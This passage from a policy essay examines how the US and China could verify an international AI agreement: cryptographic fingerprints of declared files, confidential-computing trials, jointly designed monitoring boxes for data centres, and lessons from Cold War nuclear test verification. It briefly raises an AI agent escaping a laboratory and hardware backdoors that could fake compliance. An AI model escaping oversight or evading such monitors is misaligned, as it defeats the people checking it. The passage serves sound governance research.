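Protecting secrets is the hardest part, because the declarations would include a company's most valuable information. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters calculated from a file that work like fingerprints. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint, but any change to the file would change the fingerprint. The rival would receive only the fingerprints at first. Later the company would take the files to a neutral data centre, built and guarded by both states, where a program would confirm that they matched the fingerprints, check them against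 the rules and release only the result.

Some verification methods already work on a small scale. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial in which Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran code on data they kept secret from one another. All three could inspect the code. The trial depended on confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that hides data even from the owner of the machine. Harack thinks this is good enough for ordinary commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

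Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centres today but could after about five years of serious work. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where each side would have to expose its military systems. After Shenzhen, Bessent described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, and this would be among the hardest commitments to check.

### Who has to be in the room

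| Task | One state alone | With allies | Only with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Estimate totals from sales, imports and intelligence | Track chips and the machines that make them | Compare the rival's register with the chips in its buildings |
| Watching data centres | Find large sites from construction and power supply | Build meters and network devices and try to defeat them | Agree where the devices go and what they record |
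| Checking training runs | Practise on its own companies' models | Compare methods across companies and countries | Repeat parts of the rival's runs |
| Protecting secrets | Look for weaknesses in existing chips | Run trials like the British one | Build and guard the neutral data centre |

A state can do a lot of this research before it has a partner. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that any American government programme to build very advanced AI should include a verification team. Allies can add practical experience and, for chips, control over much of the supply chain. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines which methods of the UN's nuclear inspectors could carry over to AI, which also doesn't require a Chinese partner.

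Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as a complete layer of verification that could in principle catch every kind of violation without the rival's consent. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how effective it would be and that other countries would find it hard to check.

The dispute over Soviet tests also shows the danger of applying American measurements to another country. An American analyst might estimate how much computing a Chinese data centre does from its power use. If Chinese chips did half as much work per unit of electricity as American ones, and the analyst used the American figure, the estimate would be double the true amount. Washington might then accuse Beijing of breaking a limit it had kept. The obvious way to correct the error is to measure how much electricity Chinese chips use on a known job, just as American seismologists needed a Soviet blast of known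 yield.

These methods would also do little to enforce the incident-reporting duty that Yuyuan Tantian suggested for the November session, because an agent can escape from a laboratory without using an unusual number of chips. Whistleblowers and staff interviews would be more useful. Baker and colleagues consider both fairly simple to set up, but a Chinese engineer who told Americans about an accident would take a great risk unless Beijing had agreed to protect such reports.

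### A device designed without Beijing

Suppose the United States and its allies design a sealed box for use in Chinese data centres. It sits on the network cables between groups of chips, fingerprints all the data that passes and sends the fingerprints to Washington. The Chinese operator keeps the data and later takes it to a neutral data centre for checking. If the box does only what its designers say, Washington learns no secrets.

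Chinese engineers would want to know what else the box does. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect one fully without destroying it. No one can prove that two chips are identical either, so Beijing could take apart ten boxes, find nothing wrong and still have no guarantee about the eleventh. The designers could use a simpler, older type of chip that engineers can inspect, but it might be too slow for the traffic.

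Publishing the design would help only partly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar device attached to AI chips, with a fully open design that every government could audit. But auditing the design can't show that the box delivered to a Chinese data centre matches it. If a Chinese factory made the boxes instead, the US government would worry that they sent false fingerprints. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that rivals may have to design and build such hardware together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification.

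The allied designers would also have to guess what Beijing regards as secret. A record of a chip's power use, with a thousand readings a second, can reveal some of the data the chip is processing. Precise timestamps on certain measurements could help an enemy locate a military computer. An American team would want frequent, precise readings, while Chinese experts would want the fewest that could still expose cheating, and only the two teams together could settle on a number. The designers would need Chinese help with more ordinary matters too, such as making the box work with Huawei's equipment.

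Beijing already suspects American hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied there were any. A monitoring box would invite the suspicion that it could switch off whatever it was attached to, as Pakistani officers suspected of American locks for nuclear weapons. Some proposals combine monitoring with a means of stopping forbidden work. Baker and colleagues advise caution about these and suggest requiring several parties to approve before any work is stopped.

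Even a monitoring box that no one had tampered with would sometimes stop sending data, since hardware breaks. Unless the two governments had agreed in advance how to interpret an outage and how soon an inspector could come, Washington might treat a broken part as evidence of cheating.

The two sides could address the problem of trust by installing two boxes, one designed by each side, and comparing their fingerprints. Only the Chinese box would copy the underlying data. Harack and colleagues raise this as an open question, but the 1988 experiment was a rough precedent, because each country measured both blasts with equipment it had built itself. The Chinese side would still have to control the American box's connection to the outside world. The two governments could design their electronics separately, but they would have to agree on where the boxes went, what they recorded and how to calculate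 a fingerprint.

### How much time exclusion would cost

Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install some separate devices within several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one to three years to add a secure processor and a protective case to existing chips, and two to five years if the monitoring has to be part of a new chip.

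Suppose the allies start in January 2027 and finish their box in two years. Talks with Beijing then resume, Chinese experts reject its processor, and the two sides spend another two years designing a new one, finishing at the end of 2030. Joint work from the start would probably have been slower than allied work, so it might have taken three years and finished at the end of 2029. In this invented example, excluding China delays completion by one year.

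The delay would be shorter if Beijing accepted most of the allied research and asked only for a different box. The delay could reach several years if the rejected part was inside the chip, because manufacturers would have to produce a new chip and data centres would have to install it. Excluding China for the first few months of research would do very little harm, but the harm would grow once engineers started to settle the design.

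Seven years passed between the Obninsk proposal and the first station in Kazakhstan, which suggests that politics can make the process take considerably longer than these estimates. Much of that delay, though, was due to the Reagan administration's dislike of a test ban.

A delay in developing verification does no immediate harm while Washington and Beijing have no limit to verify. But if a serious accident persuaded both governments to accept one, they could agree on it in a week and then wait years for the means to check it.

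Private experts could use some of that time, as they did in 1986. American and Chinese academics could put monitoring boxes on each other's university computers and declare a series of training runs, some of them falsely, to see whether the other team caught the lies. This would test the boxes roughly as the chemical explosions tested the seismometers. The academics could also publish their designs and pay outsiders to find flaws. Bucknall and colleagues recommend this openness because a participant might otherwise hide a backdoor that lets its government fake compliance.

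Academics can't open a company's data centre or decide how a government should respond to a suspicious reading. They also need their governments to tolerate the work. The Soviet leadership approved the NRDC's project, and Washington let the scientists travel. A device with an advanced American processor might need an export licence before a Chinese university could use it, and in 1980 export controls blocked a seismometer.
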